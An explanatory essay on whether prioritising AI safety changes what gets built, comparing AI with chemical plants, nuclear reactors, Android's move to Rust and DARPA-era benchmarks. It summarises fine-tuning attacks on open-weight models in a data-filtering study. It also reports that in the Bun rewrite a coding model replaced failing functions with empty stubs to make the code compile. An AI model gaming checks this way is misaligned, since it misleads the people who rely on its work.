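# Whether Making Safety and Control Central to AI Research Changes What Gets Built

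## What it means to make safety central, and how research priorities could reach finished systems

AI safety is the part of AI research aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse by people or the systems' own aims. It is closely tied to control, which is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system. Both have mostly been specialities. Most of the field works on making systems more capable, and safety researchers then study the results. Some researchers object that this order of work shapes the systems themselves, and that AI would turn out differently if the whole field treated safety and control as part of success. Their argument depends on researchers' values affecting what companies release, and that influence could fail at several points.

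### Two ways to build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers make a large AI model. They first collect and clean an enormous body of data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. After the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers then shape the base model's behaviour in later stages, called post-training. They may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Finally, they build the model into a product, where they can add a filter that blocks harmful requests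 or replies.

Safety can enter at any of these stages. A company might pretrain a model on everything it can gather, including papers on dangerous viruses, then train it to decline certain questions and put a filter in front of it. This is add-on safety, which means adding protections to a system that was designed without them. Safety by design means treating safety as a requirement from the first decisions, so that it influences the model's training data, training objective and structure.

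In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created a small-scale version of this contrast. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed documents bearing on biological threats. They then attacked the models by training them further on such documents, as anyone can do with a model whose weights are public. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of this training, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied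 documents.

The experiment changed only the data, not the structure of the models. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a wider programme of "safety pretraining" that also builds safety into the learning objective. It would also be too simple to treat late-stage safety as a layer added to an otherwise unchanged model. Researchers have found components tied to refusal in some model families, but the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this does not make safety as a whole an added filter.

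### Three things "central" can mean

Making safety central to AI research may simply mean giving it a larger share of the field's researchers and papers. This version of the goal is the easiest to measure, but the same year's papers can give a large share or a small one, depending on what counts as safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which brings in work on bias and privacy. It also finds that, in practice, many safety researchers and organisations use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems.

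More ambitiously, making safety central could mean changing how the field defines success. Every discipline has norms, or shared standards for which problems are worth solving and what counts as a good result, and Stuart Russell is trying to change AI's norms by proposing a new aim for the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research and which trends they take seriously. Norms are harder to observe than the number of papers, however. The two philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are applying from the one that actually governs how they use a word. For example, conference organisers could declare that safety is part of good AI research but still reward the top score on a benchmark, a fixed test used to compare systems, that has nothing to do with safety.

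Safety can also be central to a single system. It is then a design requirement that developers must meet before they go ahead, much as they must fit the model into their chips' memory.

Any of these can happen without the others. The number of safety papers could grow without changing any design, if nearly all of them examined finished systems. Universities could adopt a new standard of success while the companies with the most computing power kept the old one. Researchers can also change how a system is built before the field redefines anything, as O'Brien and colleagues did in 2025 when they chose their training data for safety.

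### From priorities to products

People usually think research priorities matter because they affect which problems researchers choose. In this view, those choices affect which methods exist and how much money and effort they take to use, which in turn affects what engineers learn to do and eventually what companies build.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that good datasets and benchmarks make a safety goal concrete and draw many researchers towards it. But a researcher can often raise a safety score by making the model more capable overall. In one of their examples, image classifiers that are more accurate in general also tend to be better at anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those in the training data. They therefore ask safety researchers for differential progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what general gains in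 capability would have brought. A method that detects more anomalies at the same level of accuracy would qualify. A field that ignores this distinction can declare safety a priority, publish many papers on it and still end up doing capability research.

Research on the chosen problems must then produce methods, and some of it does not. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences for models with public weights, because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. It adds that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capability, so developers may not know what to filter out.

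A safety method that works may still require developers to give up too much performance, money or time, a loss known as the alignment tax. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a large alignment tax in *Safety Tax*. They took a model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers, and the results differed greatly between two versions of this data.

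| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short, direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The safety training took between ten and fifteen minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the safety tax was lost performance. A developer who budgeted only for staff and computing would have missed it.

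The performance lost to safety training can vary between models. When Huang and colleagues used the long-reasoning refusals on a different model, it lost only about one percentage point on a science benchmark, though its harmful answers also fell by much less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a trade-off. Work on the problem continued in late 2026 with *SAVeR²*, which defines the tax as any drop in reasoning performance below the model's level before safety training and proposes a training method meant to avoid it. The LessWrong forum's entry on the *alignment tax* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses. Companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Research priorities most directly affect the size of the tax.

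There is little evidence that research methods reach engineers. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) compare AI safety with research on fair machine learning and on machines that work alongside people. They argue that each community has its own idea of a well-designed system, which textbooks, advisers and journals pass on and which shapes engineering and data-science courses. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. If universities taught safety as a separate course for future specialists, the engineers who choose a model's data and objective might never take it. Courses may also matter less than the choices of a few people. In his essay *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, describes a field so short of talent that when one researcher refused a billion dollars from Meta, the company reportedly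 raised its offer by five hundred million.

Companies are the last step between safety research and finished systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and barely reduces general capability. Its proposed method adds synthetic documents to an existing training mix and needs no new algorithm or architecture. Hendrycks and Mazeika list productivity pressure and competition among the forces that lead teams to cut corners, so even an easy method can go unused if a company racing a rival would lose two weeks by adopting it. They also argue that lawmakers turn to available ideas after a crisis, when a safety method that is already simple and reliable could go directly into regulation, even if companies are reluctant to adopt it.

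### The view that markets decide

On a rival account, markets, computing power and competition mostly determine what gets built, and research norms follow because researchers go where the money, jobs and working systems are. The cost of development gives this view some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and whoever pays that will want a say in the design.

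Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest form of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They argue that inventions depend on earlier inventions, and that once the prerequisites exist the next step follows quickly, often in several places at once. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also hold that attempts to forgo a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. The three have an interest in the conclusion, because their company, Mechanize, works towards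 automating the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply.

This is a strong form of technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. In the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Critics, many of them sociologists, answer that engineering leaves choices open, which people's beliefs and institutions then decide.

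Drago's essay on Meta's hiring is a reply to Mechanize, and much of it consists of historical examples. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for a long time before it could compete with fossil fuels. Drago also objects that the determinist claim can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can say that any technology societies declined must not have been decisive. Jan Kulveit, writing on LessWrong, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when a better coordinated civilisation could steer technological development.

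These replies seriously weaken the claim that everything is fixed, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that competitors will not give up a large advantage for long. Even the narrower claim leaves safety research considerable room to affect what gets built. Barnett and colleagues themselves grant that a society can easily restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more, and a safer model with a low alignment tax is such a substitute. Simultaneous discovery also doesn't settle the details of a design. Even if something like GPT-4 was bound to arrive by about 2022, that didn't determine whether its makers would filter virology out of the training data. If competition is as fierce as the determinists believe, research could still change what companies build if it lowers the tax, but probably not if it leaves the tax high. Lowering the tax may take more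 than research, however, since renewable energy also needed subsidies and capital.

### Timing, and how to test the claim

The historian Thomas Hughes, taking a position between determinists and their critics, argued that people can steer a young technology more easily than one around which institutions have grown. One reason is lock-in, in which an early design persists because people have invested in it and built skills around it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of the early Internet, whose designers wrote many protocols without security in mind, leaving a network that is still less secure than it could have been. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That estimate is weak evidence about AI because it comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition. AI companies train new models far more often than manufacturers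 design new aircraft, and they can reconsider the data and the objective each time. However, chips, software and habits carry over from one model to the next, so lock-in could occur in those.

To find out whether a priority changed what people built, one has to establish three things about each case:

- **The priority.** Did researchers or companies change where they put people and money, what they counted as success, or what they required of a design? A statement of intent is weak evidence of any of these.
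- **The systems.** Did the data, objective, structure or safeguards of working systems change, beyond what general gains in capability would have brought?
- **What would have happened anyway.** Would commercial pressure, cheaper computing or a rival group have produced the same change at about the same time?

In the filtering experiment all three are easy, because O'Brien and colleagues also trained an unfiltered model of the same size, which showed what would have happened without filtering. Historical cases rarely offer such a direct comparison. The best substitute is often a competitor with no particular interest in safety. If it built the same feature in the same year, the priority on safety probably made little difference, unless the competitor was using a method that safety researchers had already made easy to adopt.

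## Fields that moved safety into design: chemical plants, reactors and software

Stuart Russell has remarked that civil engineers do not treat building bridges that stay up as a speciality. But chemical engineering, nuclear power and software began with dangerous designs and added protection afterwards. People in each field later argued for removing the danger from the design. Chemical engineers took up the idea, though its effect on their plants is hard to measure. The nuclear industry mostly kept its original type of reactor. In software, Google has published figures showing a steep fall in one kind of flaw.

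### Chemical plants

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. The works made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a row of reactors. When one reactor cracked, the company removed it and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe, which later failed. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, have no doubt that the pipe's poor engineering was the principal cause. But they add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material, or if the control room, where 18 of the victims died, had been further away. The temperature also mattered, because the cyclohexane was above its normal boiling point and stayed liquid only under pressure, so much of it turned to vapour as soon as it escaped.

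Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, made such features his main concern. In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Kletz suggested eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them, as the engineering magazine CEP (2012) recounts. Engineers now call this inherently safer design, and the American engineering institute AIChE lists four strategies for it:

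- **Minimisation** means keeping less of a hazardous material on site.
- **Substitution** means using a less dangerous material or reaction.
- **Moderation** means using a dangerous material in a milder form or under milder conditions. Alfred Nobel did this in 1867 by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert solid to make dynamite.
- **Simplification** means leaving out parts and steps that give people opportunities for error.

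The Bhopal disaster of December 1984 shows how safety can fail when it depends on added alarms and barriers. Water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in the Indian city, and the reaction released a toxic cloud that killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to cool the tank, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But managers had shut down the refrigeration, the flare was out of service and the scrubber could not cope with the flow.

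If three barriers like these each fail one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. But a company that is cutting costs may neglect all three at once, and then the failures are not independent. A much smaller stock of methyl isocyanate would have limited the harm whatever condition the equipment was in. The plant could have managed with less, because the chemical was an intermediate that it made and then used up, and storing it in bulk was convenient but not necessary.

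Hendrycks and Mazeika informally describe risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. At a chemical plant, using less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building far from homes reduces exposure, and wearing protective clothing reduces vulnerability. Kletz concentrated on the hazard because once a dangerous chemical is removed, nobody has to maintain or switch on a safeguard against it.

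The idea spread widely among engineers, but it's harder to say how far it changed plants, partly because there is nothing to count when a designer removes a hazard before a plant is built. Habit was one obstacle, since Kletz's proposal conflicted with conventional thinking, which centred on safety devices (The Chemical Engineer, 2012). The magazine's profile *Trevor Kletz* includes the recollection that engineers already understood the importance of inventories and operating conditions but had no concept that connected them. This supports the view that a discipline's ideas affect what its members design.

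Some of these changes would probably have happened without Kletz, because smaller stocks need smaller equipment and much of the progress in shrinking plants came from the need to save money. Once a plant is built, however, cost discourages redesign, because adding an alarm is far cheaper than installing a new process. Some hazards also can't be removed. NSPE, a society of American professional engineers, accepts that a wholly safe refinery may be impossible, since fuels are useful because they release energy when they burn.

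### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and will melt if it isn't cooled, so much of the reactor's safety equipment exists to keep water flowing in an emergency.

In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate than light-water reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the American navy wanted reactors for submarines, and Westinghouse was building light-water ones. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* recounts that the early civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used the same type, and that the US government offered money and research support to companies that built power reactors.

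*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) treats this history as a case of lock-in. Some technologies get better and cheaper as more people adopt them, so an early lead can grow until a possibly inferior design dominates the market. In an invented example, a light-water reactor first costs 100 units, a rival design costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the price by 10%. If the navy has already paid for eight light-water reactors, their price has fallen through three doublings to about 73. The rival would have cost about 66 after the same eight orders, but a utility buying a single reactor has no reason to pay for the expensive early ones, so it chooses light water.

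Engineers have built reactors that depend less on emergency equipment. In 1986, the operators of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, stopped its main pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. As the reactor heated up, its parts expanded, the chain reaction died away and the core cooled without damage. The US government ended the programme in 1994. In 2021, China connected a gas-cooled reactor to its grid, with fuel meant to survive a loss of cooling, but most power reactors are still light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer design even after severe accidents.

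Defenders of light-water reactors can fairly reply that this dominant design became safer largely through additions. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators improved training and control rooms. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, they bought portable pumps and generators. Some later light-water designs go further and hold water above the reactor so that gravity can deliver it without pumps. The alternatives also have hazards. Sodium burns in air, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used graphite instead of water to slow its neutrons.

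Nobody has run a large fleet of alternatives to light-water reactors for long enough to show which design would have been safer. Cowan's "inferior" is also a judgement of light water as a technology, not a measurement of accident risk. The history does support the narrower conclusion that lock-in can keep a field from changing its basic design while still letting it make that design safer. If AI research followed the same pattern, a late emphasis on safety would produce better safeguards around familiar systems but few new kinds of system.

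### Software and the decay of old bugs

Programs written in C and C++ are prone to memory-safety bugs. If a programmer reserves space for 100 characters but forgets to check the length of the input, and someone sends 120, the extra 20 overwrite whatever is next in memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may take over the device. Other memory-safety bugs come from using a piece of memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice. Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* attributes over 60% of high-severity security vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system, to such errors. Memory-safe languages prevent most of them. Some manage memory automatically, while Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks its rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and when.

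Google (2024) divides the industry's earlier responses into three generations. Companies first patched bugs after someone found them. They then added defences that made bugs harder to exploit, and later searched for bugs with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input. These methods cost money for as long as a product lasts, and programmers keep writing new bugs. Around 2019 the Android team began shifting new development to memory-safe languages and left most old code in place.

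The results are unusually easy to follow because Google counts the vulnerabilities. ThreatDown gives the totals for 2019 and 2022, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives the latest yearly share.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | – |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
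| 2025 | – | below 20% |

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the falling share does not just reflect growth in other flaws. The phones still have many other problems. Google's November 2026 update alone fixed 216 vulnerabilities of all kinds, according to *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026).

The number fell even though most of the code remained unsafe. Google's explanation is that people find and fix bugs over time, so most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Alexopoulos and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a large study of open-source software in 2022. Google's simulation uses an average bug lifetime of 2.5 years, so the fraction of bugs left after *t* years is e^(−t/2.5). About a third of the remaining bugs disappear each year. After five years 14% are left, so Google estimates that five-year-old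 code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, the ratio is 3.4.

An imaginary program has 300 hidden memory bugs. A third of them disappear each year and new code adds another 100, so the total stays at 300. The programmers could write all or half of their new code in a safe language, assumed for simplicity to add no memory bugs. Or they could rewrite half of the old code once, removing half of its bugs, and then keep writing unsafe code.

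| Years later | All new code safe | Half of new code safe | Half of old code rewritten, new code still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 | 200 | 250 | 200 |
| 2 | 133 | 217 | 233 |
| 3 | 89 | 194 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 170 | 280 |

The rewrite gives the best result at first but the worst within two years. Changing only new code works because ongoing fixes gradually remove the old bugs.

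But this decay depends on how people search for bugs, and AI has changed that. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable memory bugs in Linux. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report that another Anthropic model found severe flaws in heavily tested programs, some of them decades old. Old code may therefore be more dangerous than past discoveries suggested. If defenders use these tools first, old bugs will disappear faster than Google assumed, but if attackers do, waiting for the bugs to disappear is a worse plan than the table suggests.

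Android is still the clearest of the three cases of a priority changing what people built. Google compares it with an industry norm of about 70%, close to where Android began, which suggests that the fall wouldn't have happened by itself. Google was also improving its old code at the same time, so the new languages may not explain all of the fall. But Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, against a historical rate of roughly 1,000 per million lines in C and C++. One bug is very little data, but even if the true number were five, Rust's rate would be about a thousand times lower.

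Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. In AI terms, the alignment tax was negative, meaning that the safer option also made development more efficient. This may explain much of Rust's adoption, since the Android team had switched partly because memory bugs were taking more resources to manage. Added protection still mattered. The team caught the one Rust bug, a buffer overflow, before any public release, and an existing defence in Android's memory system would have prevented attackers from exploiting it.

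### Whether retrofitting is becoming cheap

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes infeasible. Software rewrites used to support this. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months could take more than two years, because programmers kept adding features to the old version. If engineers can convert old systems cheaply, however, early design choices matter less and a field can leave safety until later.

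Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that the team had kept fixing crashes and leaks one at a time, despite running fuzzers around the clock. In May 2026, Sumner used an Anthropic model to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that the work would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired.

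Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so the comparison with human engineers comes from an interested party. Still, the program works, and the change in price is hard to dismiss. Willison (2026) quotes a remark that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in but "increasingly" are not.

The project depended on a nearly complete test of success, which few safety problems have. Bun had more than a million automatic checks, written in a language other than Zig or Rust, so Sumner could run them on both versions. Even then, the model sometimes met the target without doing the work. When asked to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the instructions.

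The translation also kept Bun's basic structure. It carried over one indexing error from the old code, though Rust stopped the program where the old version would have written past the end of its memory. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to make some of the safety checks the compiler would otherwise make. Engineers don't always choose a full conversion. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that Google added a Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem and left the rest of the modem's software in place.

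AI systems contain a good deal of ordinary software, such as the code that controls which files an agent may open. Developers can probably now retrofit that part cheaply. The model itself is harder to retrofit because its behaviour comes from billions of learned weights, and no million-check test defines what a safe model is. Retraining it from scratch remains expensive, so the early choice of data and objective still matters.

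### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chemical engineers could weigh the cyclohexane in a plant, and Google could count memory bugs. The harm an AI model might do has no comparable unit. A company can measure how often a model answers dangerous questions in a test, but the result depends on the questions chosen, and the model might behave differently outside the test.

Engineers in the older fields also understood how their systems failed. Rust's compiler can exclude a class of errors because computer scientists can define those errors exactly. Researchers who hope to formally prove similar guarantees about AI systems would first need an equally exact definition of harm. They often can't yet explain how training produced a particular behaviour, let alone rule it out in advance.

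Nobody wants memory bugs, either, so Google gave up nothing useful by removing them and even gained speed. Many AI hazards are more like the fuel in a refinery, which is useful as well as dangerous. A model's knowledge of viruses can help a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist. Minimisation is still possible, and the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried is a fairly direct application of Kletz's slogan. But unlike a plant manager who installs a smaller tank, developers who filter data have to worry that outsiders will supply what was removed.

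Companies replace AI models much faster than Android's old code disappears, so a safety requirement that applied only to new models could reach most users quickly if companies retired the old ones. But nobody could recall copies of models with public weights.

These fields mostly changed after something went wrong. Kletz's lecture followed Flixborough, and reactor operators made many of their improvements after meltdowns. Google changed without a major disaster, but it had a steady supply of smaller failures to count and learn from. AI developers have a similar supply of everyday errors and misuse, and the engineering record is encouraging for those problems. The record is much less helpful for a catastrophe that people could not recover from. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that such a failure is intolerable even once, so researchers would have to change the design without the accident that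 usually persuades people to act.

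## How benchmarks and funders steered AI towards large neural networks

AI researchers have already changed how they judge success once, and much of the pressure came from outside the field. Until the late 1980s, they mostly judged programs by how impressive a demonstration looked. Then DARPA, the American defence research agency, began making them compete for the best score on shared tests, and journals and conferences gradually adopted the same standard. In 2012 a large neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, won one such test by a wide margin, and most of the field then adopted neural networks. If the tests caused this shift, researchers might have built something different had they scored systems on safety, but the choice of test matters much less if the cause was faster computers.

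### From patient money to a score

Historians usually date AI as a field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Its leading figures soon disagreed about what intelligence was. Some wanted machines to reason by formal logic, others wanted to copy human problem-solving, and a smaller group built networks that loosely resembled the brain. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on 45 interviews and archives to show how little DARPA interfered in the research it funded. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programme, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, and for decades it gave similar sums each year to a few leaders at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

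One of the 26 language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) called this funding "patient money". It came with almost no checks. According to a history commissioned by DARPA, programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant-holders reacted. Most of the AI programs solved toy problems, such as puzzles or moving blocks in a simulated world, and failed on anything larger. Companies also invested heavily in expert systems, which applied hand-written if-then rules. When these systems disappointed in the late 1980s, funding became scarce.

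In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. The agency would choose the task, and teams would compete to transcribe the most words correctly from an unfamiliar recording. The winner would get the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a Carnegie Mellon program that relied on rules and a statistical model from the company BBN. The BBN model used recorded speech to learn what sounds each word was likely to produce. It won narrowly that year and easily the next, against a larger field.

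BBN's method dated from the 1960s. One of its builders told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". Earlier computers had also been too slow to train it well. The contest therefore revealed an advantage that better computers had made possible, and within two years it settled an argument that had divided theorists for twenty years. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first scored tests to the late 1950s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA added the authority and money to make them the norm.

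The norm then spread beyond speech. Researchers founded the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992 because a shortage of shared data was holding back language technology (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). Computer vision acquired its own contests, and over time a record score became almost a requirement for publishing at the main conferences. One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues in an interview that DARPA wanted to see the metrics every year after Anthony Tether took over the agency in 2001.

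The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was good for the field. Some missed the old willingness to fund strange ideas. Others said scores helped people exchange ideas and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but didn't work. The second group has a strong case, because the field had spent three decades on toy problems. But a single score leaves out whatever it doesn't measure, such as how much data a method needs. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed when a method learned well from little data. Tables that gave only the final accuracy later replaced most of these curves.

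### How large datasets changed the test

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, explain how a field's preference for one kind of model can reinforce itself. In their account, researchers committed to a type of model, such as neural networks or decision trees, expect its early successes to carry over to other problems. This commitment first affects which problems they choose. For example, when neural networks were poor at causal reasoning, many researchers tried to improve them instead of working on models that were already better at it.

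The same researchers also promote whatever their type of model needs. Neural networks need very large datasets and chips that can multiply big tables of numbers quickly. As more people worked on neural networks, companies collected the data, wrote free software that made the networks easier to build and designed chips for them. Researchers who preferred another type of model had to make do with tools made for neural networks.

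Finally, researchers begin to judge every model under the conditions that suit the popular one. Suppose one method recognises 80% of pictures after learning from 1,000 examples and 85% after a million, while another recognises 60% and 95%. A hospital with 1,000 scans should choose the first method. But the second will win any contest that supplies a million pictures, and if every important contest does, people will conclude that the second method is better in general.

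Dotan and Milli's main example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. When the ImageNet paper came out in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs couldn't reliably recognise one. From 2010, ImageNet's makers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to sort images into 1,000 classes. The 2010 contest used about 1.46 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the better-known contest at the time, had 20 classes and fewer than 20,000 images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were neural networks.

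Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won four other vision contests with neural networks in the previous 16 months, but few people changed course, so the victory alone doesn't explain this rush. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size made the difference, because it persuaded researchers that progress would come from more data and computing power. AlexNet's makers wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are chips originally meant for graphics). The computing power behind leading results had been doubling about every two years, but after 2012 it doubled roughly every three and a half months.

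Koch and Peterson explain convincingly how a preference sustains itself, but they do less to show that ImageNet's size changed people's minds. A ten-point margin in a hard contest might have changed them whatever the size of the dataset, and they don't compare it with the margins in Schmidhuber's earlier wins. They also don't establish that another type of model would have done better under fairer tests. In their count of methods across 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, work on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed flat in a fast-growing field. Biased tests would produce this pattern, but so would neural networks that were much better than the alternatives.

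Researchers who adopted large neural networks gave up the ability to follow how a system reaches a decision. A person can follow a small decision tree step by step, but nobody can do the same with the millions of connections in AlexNet. This matters for control because people find it hard to correct a system whose reasoning they can't follow. The ImageNet contest didn't penalize entrants for building such systems.

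### What influential papers valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined what the field was rewarding. It covered the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities that the paper treated as desirable.

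| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Gave at least some justification for a link to a social need | 15% |
| Mentioned or discussed possible negative impacts | 2% |

Even "efficiency" usually meant the ability to train a larger model. Only 15% of the papers that emphasized efficiency emphasized using few resources. Of the two papers in the bottom row, one discussed negative impacts and the other only mentioned them. The sample included work on face-swapping and identifying people in images.

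The team chose famous papers because such papers reflect what the field admires and influence what others write. So the percentages don't describe the average machine-learning paper, let alone work at specialist conferences on ethics or safety. The sample also ends in 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors for statements about the wider impact of their work.

Labelling the papers also required judgement. Pairs of readers checked 40% of them, and their agreement about which values a paper contained was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more about negative impacts, at 0.79. The finding that these papers rarely mention harms is therefore firmer than the exact ranking of efficiency and novelty.

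*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader but less detailed study, which used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer-vision researchers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while those in fields such as human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing mentioned novelty and efficiency less and openness more, which suggests that standards of success vary across computer science. In AI subfields, mentions of seven of the ten values grew over the decade, though this may only mean that researchers got better at promoting their work.

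Safety was not one of the ten values. The closest categories were societal implications and a combined category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. The team chose values that were already popular in a sample of 100 abstracts, so they could easily have missed a rare concern. The word lists are also error-prone, and an abstract has little room for caveats about harm.

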